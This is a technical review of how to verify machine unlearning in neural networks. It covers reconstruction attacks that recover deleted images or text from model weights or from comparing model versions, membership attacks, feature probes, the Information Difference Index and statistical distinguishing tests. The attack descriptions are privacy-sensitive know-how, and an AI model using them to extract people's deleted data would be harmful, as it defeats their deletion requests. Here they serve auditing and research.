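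They also made an MNIST network forget the digit 3 by training it on random labels, as Graves and colleagues had done. UnlearnGuard still recovered images that closely resembled the original 3s, and more of them than before. Xu, Zhu and Zhou explain that random labelling trains the network on the forgotten images again, so their gradients enter the weights a second time. When Graves and colleagues used the same kind of unlearning, the prototype disappeared almost at once. The two results are compatible, because random labels break the link between the output "3" and pictures of a 3 without removing the pictures' influence on the weights.

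However, UnlearnGuard has a narrow range. In the formula, $\lambda_i$ is zero for every image far from the boundary between classes, so the method cannot recover those images. In one MNIST experiment with 500 training images, about 255 had a recovered match with an SSIM above 0.15, a low threshold at which a match shows only part of the original. Failure to recover an image after unlearning is informative only if the method could recover it beforehand, which the procedure also tests.

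The theory also assumes that the unlearned weights have the same form as fully trained ones. A retrained network may meet this assumption, but one that has been edited or had noise added may not. Recovery could then fail because the formula no longer holds, even though the information remains in the weights. In the experiments, recovery still worked after 20% of the weights in each layer were randomly removed, so the method tolerates some disturbance.

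### Comparing the model before and after

All the tests so far examine an unlearned model on its own. Even a perfect deletion gives little protection against someone who kept the original model, because they can compare the two. Suppose a club publishes the average age of its ten members, which is 40. One member leaves and asks the club to delete their record, and the new average is 39. The new average contains nothing about the former member, but anyone who has both averages can work out that the ages added up to 400 before and 351 afterwards, so the former member is 49.

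*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that reconstruction also works on models as simple as linear regression. An attacker with the model from before and after a deletion can recover the deleted record almost perfectly, even when the update gives the same result as retraining.

In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended this to deep networks. They trained each network on 80% of the data, trained it further on the rest, and then removed one image from this second part. Their approximate method was single gradient unlearning, so the difference between the models before and after removal is exactly a multiple of the removed image's gradient. The main object was recognisable in the reconstructions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which has larger photographs.

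For exact unlearning, Hu and colleagues went back to the network from the first stage and repeated the second stage without the image. This is exact only for the second part of the data. Because both models start from the same weights, the difference between them is more informative than it would be after a full retraining from new random weights. Hu and colleagues still could not clearly recover the images in the main experiment. Some became recognisable only when the second stage used between 2 and 16 images, so that a single image accounted for much of the training.

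The numerical scores do not capture these differences well. In a test with eight training images, the average pixel error was 0.233 for exact unlearning and 0.246 for approximate unlearning. The averages on LPIPS, a measure designed to match how different two images look to people, were 0.339 and 0.319. Exact unlearning therefore leaks more by pixel error and approximate unlearning leaks more by LPIPS, though neither gap is large. The reconstruction with the worst LPIPS score, 0.556, still showed the outline of an animal. Hu and colleagues therefore treat such scores only as a reference. The same caution applies to their test of defences, which uses an LPIPS of 0.5 as the point at which an image becomes too blurred to reveal anything.

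The class of the removed images was easier to infer than their appearance. The attacker only queried both models and looked for the class in which confidence fell most. On STL-10, after exact unlearning of a whole class, the attack identified the right class in nine cases out of ten. When only a tenth of the class was removed, it succeeded in three cases out of ten after exact unlearning and nine out of ten after approximate unlearning.

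Language models show a similar gap between exact and approximate unlearning. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text from two versions of a model. Its white-box attack recovered 51% of the deleted samples exactly when the second version came from NPO, one of the approximate methods in the training-order experiments, and 5% when it came from retraining. Retraining changes the weights in many ways unrelated to the deleted text, which probably hides most of the changes caused by deleting it.

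*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025), which also covers image classifiers, finds that attackers can reconstruct data better from the difference between the original and unlearned models than from the original model alone. A company can reduce this risk by changing the unlearned model further before releasing it. Hu and colleagues conclude that their defences greatly reduce accuracy, but in one of their results, further training on 100 extra images at a moderate learning rate raised the average LPIPS to 0.50 and improved accuracy by 17%.

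Some researchers treat this kind of reconstruction as a check on unlearning. The survey by Li and colleagues lists an attack that uses the change in a model's outputs among the ways to verify that a sample has been removed. But the attack depends on a change in the sample's influence on the model. If a company ignored the deletion request and released the original model again, the two versions would be identical, so the attacker would recover nothing and the company would get a perfect score on this check.

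## Are internal features a better place to look than weights?

Model inversion can return noise even when the network's encoder still computes every feature of a cat. A tester with the weights can instead examine those features directly by feeding images to the network and recording each layer's activations.

Some measures of features avoid part of the problem with comparing weights, because they don't depend on the order of a layer's units. Suppose a layer has two units with outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a linear probe recognises cats by the score $3h_1-h_2$. Swapping the units can change the network's weights a lot, but if the probe's two weights are swapped as well, every image gets the same score as before. The best accuracy a probe can reach therefore stays the same, and so does the mutual information between the features and the class. A raw distance between two networks' features can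 change, because it compares the units one by one. The features also still vary with the training seed.

### Retraining only the head

Jeon and colleagues began with a control, an unlearning method that leaves the encoder unchanged. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose head is a single linear layer, and made it forget one class by training only that layer. The training target was the original model's predictions with the forgotten class removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 100%. For example, if the forgotten class is "cat" and the original model gives a picture 90% for "cat", 7% for "dog" and 3% for "deer", the new target is 70% for "dog" and 30% for "deer".

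This took 6.2 seconds, while five published methods took between 177 and 386 seconds. A membership attack labelled 10.6% of the forgotten images as training data in the retrained model and 2.1% in the control. This 8.6-point gap was the smallest among the six methods. The control's predictions also had the second-lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) from those of the retrained model. In a longer comparison with twelve other methods, the control came closer to the retrained model on the attack than nine of them, even though its encoder had forgotten nothing.

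*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) includes the reverse control, which freezes the last layer and lets only the encoder change. One method, Boundary Expand, performed much worse under this restriction, which suggests that it normally works mostly by changing the last layer.

Jeon and colleagues then tested how much information about the forgotten class a new head could get from each encoder. They froze the encoder, replaced the model's head with a random one, and trained the new head on a random 2% of the training data (1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class). With the retrained model's encoder, the new head recognised at most 41% of test images from the forgotten class. With encoders from three unlearning methods, it recognised more than 82%. The three methods were training on random labels; SalUn, which also uses random labels but changes only the weights that seem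 most important to the forget set; and Bad-T, which trains the network to imitate an incompetent "teacher" on the forget set.

### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues turned this comparison into a score, the Information Difference Index, which they presented in 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026. For class forgetting, they label each image $Y=1$ if it belongs to the forget set and $Y=0$ otherwise. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ is the amount of information, in nats, that the features $Z_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ contain about the label.

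Nobody can calculate this exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it with a second network, the critic. The critic freezes everything up to layer $\ell$, resets the later layers to random weights and trains them to turn the features into a vector $f(z)$. It also learns two vectors, $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, one for each label. Training maximises

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_k)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_j)}}$$

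over batches of $K$ images. The fraction compares an image's score with its own label to its average score with all the labels in the batch. If the features reveal nothing about the label, the critic can do no better than zero. Suppose instead that a batch has one forget-set image and five others, and that the critic can tell them apart perfectly. The forget-set image then contributes $\ln 6\approx1.79$ and each of the others $\ln 1.2\approx0.18$, for an average of 0.45 nats. This is all the information the label contains.

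The next step adds up the layers and subtracts the retrained model's values, and the last step divides by the same quantity for the original model:

$$\mathrm{IDI}(u)=\frac{\sum_\ell\big[I(Z^{u}_\ell;Y)-I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y)\big]}{\sum_\ell\big[I(Z^{o}_\ell;Y)-I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y)\big]},$$

where $u$, $r$ and $o$ stand for the unlearned, retrained and original models. Suppose two layers have 0.45 and 0.44 nats in the original model, 0.42 and 0.33 in the retrained one, and 0.44 and 0.37 in the unlearned one. The unlearned model exceeds the retrained one by $0.02+0.04=0.06$, the original exceeds it by $0.03+0.11=0.14$, and the index is 0.43. In practice the sum covers only the last two blocks of layers in a ResNet-18 and the last three in larger networks, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in earlier layers.

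An index of 1 means the features reveal as much about the forgotten class as they did before unlearning. The head-only control scores exactly 1. An index of 0 means they reveal as much as a retrained model's features do, and a negative index means they reveal less, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning. *Erase at the Core* (2026), which uses the index on ResNet-50, interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the model has more information about the forget set than the original had.

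Jeon and colleagues say that an index of 0 means the unlearned model is indistinguishable from the retrained model, which is too strong. If the unlearned model in the example had 0.45 and 0.30 nats, the excess in one layer would cancel the shortfall in the other, and the index would be 0 even though the first layer still revealed everything it did in the original model.

### What the index found

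The table gives results for three set-ups. ViT is a vision transformer, a network built from attention layers instead of convolutions. ImageNet-1K is a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the models had to forget five of those classes. The membership column shows the percentage of forgotten images that the attack labelled as training data.

| Method | Membership attack, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Index, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Index, ViT, CIFAR-10 | Index, ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K |
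|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 10.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 2.1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.87 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| SCRUB | 19.7 | −0.06 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Retraining the last ten layers | 15.2 | −0.35 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
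| COLA | 12.6 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, first pulls the features of each retained class into a tight cluster, so that images of the forgotten class fall into those clusters. It then trains the whole network on the retain set.

Only COLA scores consistently. SCRUB nearly matches retraining on ResNet-18 but seems to have removed almost nothing from the ViT's features. Part of this variation probably comes from the settings, because Jeon and colleagues chose each method's step size and training time based on accuracy on the forget and test sets, not on changes in the features. COLA is designed to change the features, and its designers also created the index.

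The effect of one setting can be worked out from another of their tables, which replaces the retrained model with other reference models. One of these is a network trained further on the retain set with a step size five times larger than usual. If $a$ is the reference model's own index on the ordinary scale, changing to that reference gives

$$\mathrm{IDI}_{\text{new}}=\frac{\mathrm{IDI}-a}{1-a}.$$

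Solving for $a$ with the published values gives about 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on CIFAR-100. With the usual step size, the same method scores 0.67 and 0.61. An index therefore describes the result of one engineer's choices, and may be a poor guide to the method in general.

The index varied little on ResNet-18, where its standard deviation over five CIFAR-10 trials never exceeded 0.03. The membership score for Bad-T, by comparison, had a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 43 points. The index varied more on the ViT, with standard deviations of up to 0.29. The ranking of six methods on CIFAR-100 stayed the same when Jeon and colleagues changed the proportion of forget-set images in the sample.

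### The case against earlier measures, and against this one

Jeon and colleagues argue that earlier white-box measures are unreliable. They say weight distances take too much computation and vary too much with the randomness of training, the Fisher score contradicted its own theory, and model inversion relies on people judging pictures. They were proposing a competing measure, but the experiments on seeds, the efficacy score and the reconstructed digits support much of their criticism.

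They also tested membership attacks that use features or gradients instead of outputs. On CIFAR-100, the feature attack succeeded 53% of the time against each of the original model, the retrained model and an untrained network, so it could not distinguish a model that had learned the class from one that had learned nothing. The untrained network scored −1.28 on the index for CIFAR-10 and −2.96 for CIFAR-100.

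Jeon and colleagues regard those negative values as correct, because an untrained network has no residual information. But true mutual information does not depend on how hard the features are to decode. Random layers can scramble a picture without destroying the information in it, such as whether it shows a cat. The negative values more likely mean that the critic, which has only a few layers, failed to learn to decode the scrambled features. The index therefore measures how much information one kind of critic can extract after a certain amount of training.

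For language models, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) defines leftover knowledge as what a trained decoder can extract, and treats the result as a lower bound. A high score is therefore evidence of leftover knowledge, but when the score is low, a better decoder might still extract more. The Information Difference Index lacks even this one-sided guarantee, because it is the difference between two lower bounds and can be too high or too low.

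The method used to read the features affects the result in image classifiers too. Gao and colleagues tested two methods on networks unlearned with SCRUB. In two set-ups where output accuracy on the forgotten class was zero, linear probes identified 75% and 78% of its images, while a simpler rule, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average feature, identified 55% and 48%. *Forgotten but Recognizable* also reports that, for three unlearning methods, a small neural network recovered more of the forgotten classes than the paper's standard probe did.

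The index normally needs a retrained model, and Jeon and colleagues object to using output measures in practice for the same reason. They suggest using any reasonable unlearned model as the reference instead. The formula above shows that this leaves the ranking of methods unchanged but moves the zero point. On CIFAR-100, a network with its last five layers retrained scores 0.06 against the retrained model, 0.23 against one substitute and −0.25 against another, so it could seem to have forgotten too little or too much, depending on the substitute. Computing the index for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 takes 40 to 50 minutes, or 3 to 4 minutes with a smaller sample, whereas retraining took more than five hours.

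A low index can also come from damage to the model. On ImageNet-1K, retraining the last ten layers gave an index of −0.05, but test accuracy was 66%, compared with 76% for full retraining. Jeon and colleagues therefore warn against using the index alone.

### Random examples

The label $Y$ does not work when the forget set is a random sample from every class. A forgotten cat picture and a retained one look alike, so features used to recognise cats cannot separate them. For such requests, Jeon and colleagues use a different index, which measures how much the features of images from the forget set alone reveal about each image's class. They expect the original model to score higher than the retrained one, because the original was trained on those images with their labels.

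This version measures something less closely tied to the request. The test removed 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class, and the retrained model still classified 96% of them correctly. Any good classifier's features will reveal the classes of these images, so the index depends on the small difference that remains. General damage to the model can remove that difference. One method, which pushes many weights towards zero, scored −0.16 while its test accuracy was four points below the retrained model's.

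Training on random labels scored 0.08 on the white-box index, close to retraining. However, the membership attack, a simple output test, labelled only 22% of the forgotten images as training data after random labelling, compared with 75% for the retrained model. In this case, the output test detected a large difference from retraining that the index did not.

### Comparison with a population of retrained models

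Jeon and colleagues' index assigns the retrained model a score of exactly zero, although retraining with another seed would give somewhat different features. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured this variation in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without the aeroplanes, and an eleventh as a control, then compared seven unlearning methods with the ten.

Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), applied to the last features before the head. For each network, the tester subtracts the average feature and takes the dot product of the features for every pair of images. The result is a table of how similar the network makes each pair. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred features of two networks, with one row per image, the measure is the cosine similarity between their tables:

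$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}.$$

Swapping units changes no dot product, so it has no effect on the score. Identical tables give 1.

The similarity between two retrained models did not reach 1. Yong and colleagues compared all pairs among the ten retrained models and resampled the models 10,000 times to get a range of normal values. The range was 0.78 to 0.84 on aeroplanes and 0.91 to 0.94 on retained images. They marked a model as inconsistent with retraining if its similarity fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamplings. The eleventh retrained model fell outside in about 0.1% of them. A tester with only one retrained model might have taken a similarity of 0.80 on aeroplanes as a sign of failure, although it is within the normal range.

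The results for the methods that brought accuracy on aeroplanes to about zero while keeping accuracy on the other classes above 96% were:

| Model | Membership attack (%) | CKA on forgotten images | CKA on retained images | Linear probe on the forgotten class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 98.2 |
| Eleventh retrained model | 26.3 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 45.1 |
| SCRUB | 40.2 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 46.0 |
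| Amnesiac | 4.2 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 74.7 |
| SSD | 4.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | 10.8 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 83.4 |
| POUR-D | 11.0 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 70.2 |

Yong and colleagues found that SCRUB, Amnesiac and SSD succeeded at the output, but their features were inconsistent with retraining. (The settings for "Amnesiac" list an optimiser and five passes of training, so this is probably a version that trains on wrong labels rather than one that subtracts logged updates.) POUR-P and POUR-D, which act on the features directly, came closer but were still outside the range on aeroplanes. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR reduced accuracy on the retained classes.

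Some of the inconsistency comes from damage to features that should have stayed the same. The original model's similarity on retained images was 0.92, within the range for retrained models, but SCRUB lowered it to 0.82. On aeroplanes, too, SCRUB left the model further from the retrained models than the original was.

The linear probe gives almost the opposite result for SCRUB. It identifies aeroplanes from SCRUB's features about as accurately as from a retrained model's, whereas it identifies them most accurately from the features of POUR-P, one of the best methods by CKA. This is probably because CKA on the forget set compares aeroplanes only with other aeroplanes, so it doesn't depend on how far they lie from ships or birds, which is what a probe uses. Yong and colleagues' proof that outputs are insufficient shows the difference. It adds one fixed vector to the features of every forgotten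 image without changing the last layer's output. Centring removes that vector, so CKA on the forget set would be exactly 1, but a linear probe could detect the change.

Another of their measures does detect such a shift, by comparing the direction in which unlearning moves the average feature with the direction in which retraining moves it. For aeroplanes, the cosine similarity was 0.93 for SCRUB and 0.96 for the eleventh retrained model. For retained images, it was −0.28 for SCRUB and 0.54 for the retrained model. SCRUB therefore moved the average feature of the retained images roughly the wrong way, and more than four times as far as retraining did.

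Relearning gave a third ordering of the methods, which neither CKA nor the probe reliably predicted. Yong and colleagues trained the models on five aeroplane pictures until they recognised 90% of test aeroplanes. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD took 25 to 35 passes and POUR-D 15 or 16, and both kept more accuracy on the other classes than the retrained models did. SCRUB took only four or five, but by then it misclassified every image from the other classes, so it may have learned little more than to answer "aeroplane". Amnesiac never recovered, although a probe could identify 75% of aeroplanes from its features.

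The range of normal values also depends on how the experiment is set up. All the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which probably makes the retrained models more alike than if they had started from random weights. In the three earlier layers that Yong and colleagues examined, even the original model had a similarity of about 0.9 to a retrained one, so testing only those layers would have shown little difference. The unlearned models looked closer to retrained ones under another similarity measure, SVCCA. The experiments on larger datasets and networks used one retrained model each, and none covered requests to forget particular images.

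Training the ten reference models took just under an hour in total on one graphics processor, and the same ten served for every method. That is practical for a benchmark on small images. For a large language model, Yong and colleagues suggest retraining only the later adaptation stage without the deleted examples, but this cannot test deletion from the pretraining data.

### Memory or general features?

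A probe's accuracy on a class left out of retraining varies a lot between studies. On CIFAR-10 it was at most 41% for Jeon and colleagues, 45% for Yong and colleagues, and 77% in the experiment by Gao and colleagues described at the start. The studies trained their networks and probes differently, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

Probe results also vary widely by class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested linear probes on networks retrained without one of TinyImageNet's 200 classes. The probes recovered between 34% and 78% of the omitted class, depending on which it was, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A relearning method in the same paper, which doesn't use the original training data, also raised the retrained networks' accuracy on the omitted class from zero to between 22% and 50%. No single probe threshold could separate memory from general features across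 these classes.

The probe can score well even if the network doesn't remember the forgotten class, because the network has learned general features from other classes and the tester trains the probe on labelled pictures of the forgotten one. A high score therefore shows only that the features make the class easy to learn. To correct for this, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) subtracts the probe's accuracy on a retrained model.

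The amount by which probe accuracy exceeds that of a retrained model is much better evidence than the accuracy alone. If probes correctly identify 83% of aeroplanes from POUR-P's features and 45% from a retrained model's, the retain set alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The excess may still come from general features that the aeroplanes helped to sharpen, with no trace of any particular picture. That is a failure if the request was to remove the data's influence, but someone worried about one photograph can conclude very little from the excess.

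Some deletion requests require more than retraining can achieve. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) considers features that a company releases for others to build on. New probes recovered forgotten classes from a retrained model's features, including a dog in a photograph. In a test with three-dimensional shapes, the training shapes whose features in the retrained model were closest to those of a forgotten piano were all pianos. The paper's own method, ERASE, removed these similarities and kept accuracy on the forgotten classes near zero even with new probes. A model treated with ERASE would probably score below zero on the Information Difference Index and count as over-unlearned. This is a fault if the aim is to reproduce retraining, but some deletion requests intend it, because nobody should be able to recognise the class from the released features.

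## How can a white-box check itself be tested?

Yong and colleagues found that feature similarity, a linear probe and a relearning test each ranked the same unlearned models in a different order. The scores alone don't show which measure to trust. A tester can learn more by trying each measure on networks for which the correct result is already clear.

### Four control networks

"Range" in this table means the spread of readings from several retrained models.

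| Control network | How the tester makes it | Reading a sound measure should give |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched original | Skips the unlearning | Outside the range, if the forget set left a mark on the network |
| Second retrained model | Retrains without the forget set, using a new seed | Inside the range |
| Output-only edit | Changes the head and leaves the encoder alone | Same as the original, for a measure of the encoder |
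| Random damage | Adds noise to the weights without using the forget set | Outside the range, or at least not a pass |

The first two controls set the ends of the scale. Verification error can fail them because a second retrained model may lie as far away as the original does. The efficacy score would fail the third control because resetting the head changes the score enormously. Jeon and colleagues' index passes this control, since it gave their head-only model the correct score of exactly 1. Displacement fails the fourth control because random noise moved the Qwen model almost as far as effective pruning did.

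The original model, before any unlearning, is a useful control only if it differs from a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Mislabelled or atypical images therefore make a better test than ordinary cat pictures.

### Three conditions before any score

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) checked the experiment itself before interpreting any score. They studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each original model learned 1,000 questions through an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen base model, and then had to forget 100 of those questions. The retrained model had an adapter trained on the other 900.

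The first condition is that the original must have memorised the forget set. With $F$ for accuracy on the forget set, $R$ for accuracy on the retain set, and $o$ and $r$ for the original and retrained models,

$$F_o-F_r\ge 0.15,\qquad |R_o-R_r|\le 0.03,$$

and no forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set. MLLMU-Bench, a set of questions about fictitious people, failed because the original answered only 18.9% of the forget questions and the retrained model 6.2%. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set.

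The second condition is that the scoring separates right answers from wrong ones. One lenient rule accepts any reply that contains the right letter. When the prompt left out the answer options, an untrained model scored 87% by this rule, and 84% when the researchers set the rule to accept a wrong letter instead.

The third condition is that the code must do what the researchers intended. Khan and colleagues put known bugs back into their training program one at a time. The correct program raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on unseen questions. Training for only one pass cut this difference to 2 points, and computing the loss on the question as well as the answer cut it to −4. Both faulty runs finished without an error message.

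White-box measures need the same conditions. If the original model never learned the forget set, its features will resemble a retrained model's whether or not the unlearning method works.

### Activation distance

Khan and colleagues then tested five criteria, one of them internal. For each forget question $x$, let $a(x)$ be the output of the language model's second-to-last layer, averaged over all positions in the prompt. The *activation distance* is

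$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\lVert a_u(x)-a_r(x)\rVert_2 .$$

It compares the two models unit by unit, which is reasonable here because all the adapters share one base model. The standard of comparison was the distance to the retrained model's behaviour,

$$D=|F_u-F_r|+|R_u-R_r| .$$

If the retrained model answers 80% of the forget questions and 95% of the retain questions, an unlearned model that answers 70% and 90% has a $D$ of 0.15.

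Six methods, three step sizes and three base models gave 234 unlearned models, of which 170 were "healthy", with at least 70% accuracy on the retain set. For each criterion a lower value is supposed to be better, so a useful one should correlate positively with $D$:

| Criterion | Rank correlation with $D$, all models | Healthy models only |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy | −0.51 | +0.47 |
| Retain-set error | +0.63 | – |
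| Success of a membership attack | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Activation distance | +0.58 | −0.07 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between outputs | +0.36 | −0.19 |

Across all models, forget-set accuracy correlates with $D$ in the wrong direction because the largest updates pushed it far below the retrained model's 77 to 85% and also ruined retain-set accuracy. The membership attack showed no reliable link with $D$ in either group. It also failed a known-answer control, because in one set-up it separated forget questions from unseen ones better in the retrained model (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the original (0.01).

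Khan and colleagues warn that part of the correlation in the first two rows is built in, because $D$ is calculated from those same accuracies. Activation distance doesn't enter $D$, so its correlation of 0.58 is better evidence. But the correlation disappears among healthy models, which means activation distance mostly separated ruined models from working ones.

This is not conclusive evidence against activation distance, because $D$ itself consists of two output accuracies. A model could retain every feature of the forget set and still have a $D$ of zero. An internal measure that agreed perfectly with $D$ would provide no additional information.

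A second comparison uses the original model, before any unlearning. Judged by $D$, 132 of the 170 healthy models were closer to the retrained model than the original was, but judged by activation distance, 159 were farther away. The median model's activation distance was 13 to 31% greater than the original's, depending on the set-up. Khan and colleagues conclude that matching the retrained model's scores is different from matching the model itself.

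Geometry may explain much of the second result, even though it looks like a failure to forget. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an edit that isn't aimed at the retrained model will be nearly perpendicular to the line towards it. A perpendicular move half as long as the original gap leaves the model $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$ times as far from the retrained model, whether or not the edit removes the information. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that activation distance grows with the size of the update. They also retrained only one model per set-up, so nobody knows how far apart two retrained models would be.

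Another of their experiments, which looked for forgotten knowledge by reordering the answer options, supports this caution. After ordinary training, the unlearned models recovered answers about as often as the retrained ones. After training on several option orders, the unlearned models recovered 25% of the answers they had lost on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, against 6% for the retrained model. In both experiments, nearly all the healthy models were farther from retraining in activation distance, so the distance did not show whether the answers were easier to recover.

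### Rankings over repeated runs

In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) present software that runs the same unlearning methods over many seeds. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT to recognise 105 celebrities, with ten seeds each, and removed either one person or a random 0.1% of the images. Their "layer-wise distance" adds up squared differences over every layer, so it is the verification error. Their "activation distance" differs from Khan and colleagues' because it compares the final class probabilities, which makes it an output measure.

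These are the averages for the ViT when it had to forget one person:

| Method | Weight distance to retrained model | Output distance on forgotten person | Accuracy on forgotten person | Accuracy on other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | – | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Bad-T | 34.0 | 0.48 | 17.9% | 98.9% |
| Random labels | 36.9 | 0.81 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| UNSIR | 39.4 | 0.61 | 35.5% | 99.5% |
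| SSD | 63.4 | 0.42 | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| Loss-free SSD | 86.8 | 0.48 | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| Further training on the retain set | 105.3 | 0.56 | 0.0% | 77.1% |

Which method comes closest to retraining depends on the measure. Bad-T is closest in weights, SSD in outputs on the forgotten person, and random labels in accuracy. Andreou and colleagues don't calculate rank correlations, but their averages give a correlation between weight distance and output distance of −0.2 on the forgotten person and +0.2 for random images. On the retained people the two distances agree much better, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.97. In the ViT, then, weight distance seems to have reflected damage to what the model should keep, and to have been a poor measure of forgetting.

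On ResNet-18, weight distance barely differed between the six methods when the request was to forget one person. All of them ended between 31.5 and 32.3 from the retrained model, although accuracy on the forgotten person ranged from 0 to 89%. The original and retrained models were probably so far apart that the methods' changes to the weights had little effect on the distance. The distance between those two models would settle this, but Andreou and colleagues don't report it.

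The output distances for ResNet-18 can't all be right. The retrained model and the random-label model both classify at least 97% of the retained test images correctly, so they agree on nearly all of them. When two models choose the same class, the squared distance between their lists of probabilities is below 1, and otherwise it is at most 2. The root-mean-square distance should therefore be at most about 1.01, but the table gives 1.05. The cause is unclear. Comparing a network with itself on the same images takes seconds and can catch some errors of this kind, because the distance must be zero.

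Andreou and colleagues present the numbers as a demonstration of the software on one dataset and advise against using them to rank methods. Their design does use its runs well, because under the variance formula from Lanyon and colleagues, a fixed number of unlearning runs gives the most precise average when each run starts from a different original model. However, each original model requires another round of training.

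### Can anyone tell the two models apart?

A tester can also check, without measuring distance, whether a procedure can tell unlearned models from retrained ones better than chance. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) sets this up as a game. The attacker has the training data, the original model and a description of the unlearning method, and chooses the forget set. A referee unlearns that set from the original model, trains a control model without it, and gives both to the attacker in random order to identify which is which.

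Their attacker uses one of two scores. MIAScore is the result of a membership attack. KLDScore is the KL divergence of a network's predictions from the original model's, summed over slightly noisy copies of the forgotten images. Unlearned models usually stay closer to the original than a control does, so KLDScore can distinguish them from controls. MIAScore often distinguishes them in the opposite direction, because several methods push it below the level of a network that never saw the images.

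Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10: Bad-T, amnesiac unlearning, SSD and certified deep unlearning, which extends certified removal to deep networks. Over 128 trials with random forget sets, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size. When a whole class was removed, the attacker was always right. KLDScore also identified certified deep unlearning every time at each of five noise levels from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$.

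Both scores use only outputs, but an attacker with the weights can compute them too, so a method that fails this test also fails the white-box version. However, failure doesn't show that the network holds readable information about the forget set. A model can be distinguishable because it is damaged, or merely close to the original model, without revealing anything about a particular picture.

Brimhall and colleagues prove that when training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can pass the test, because the attacker can run the method on the original model and see which of the two networks matches exactly. But retraining from scratch with a seed announced in advance is also deterministic, so the attacker could repeat it and recognise the result every time, even though no forgotten image had any influence on it. Brimhall and colleagues suggest a weaker game in which the attacker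 doesn't have the original model.

Brimhall and colleagues also list certified deep unlearning as deterministic, but that method ends by adding random noise to every weight. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the method's failure, and the evidence for KLDScore's success is experimental.

### Setting retraining to zero

In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) build one of the controls into the score. Their attacker plays much the same membership game as in Hayes and colleagues' work, with forget and unseen sets of equal size. The tester then swaps the two sets, repeats the training and unlearning, and averages the results.

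Suppose an attack answers "forgotten" for 70% of the images in group A and 40% in group B, on a model retrained without either group. The attacker seems to have an advantage of 30 points when A is the forget set and a disadvantage of 30 points when B is. The average is correctly zero, because the attack was responding only to how the groups look. Now suppose the model was trained on the forget set and never unlearned it. The rates might be 90% for A and 40% for B after training on A, and 70% for A and 60% for B after training on B. The advantages are then 50 and −10 points, and their average of 20 points reflects the model's memory of the training images.

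Tu and colleagues report one minus the advantage, using the strongest of several attacks. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 0.993 and the original model 0.587. Two methods that trained only the last layer scored 0.574 and 0.576, so the test correctly scored these edits as no unlearning. SSD scored 0.888, which, by these attacks, puts it about 74% of the way from the original model to the retrained one.

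They also prove that an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee bounds the advantage. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.1, and their experiments used values of 50 or more, so the results support the general trend but not the bound.

### From guesses to a lower bound

If unlearning satisfies the formal guarantee with $\delta=0$, an attacker who must tell an unlearned model from a retrained one is right with probability at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$. A success rate of $p$ therefore shows that

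$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0.41 for 60% and 4.6 for 99%. The tester only estimates $p$, however, and one yes-or-no guess per run gives little certainty. With ten runs and no mistakes, an auditor of this type still could not establish any $\varepsilon$ above zero.

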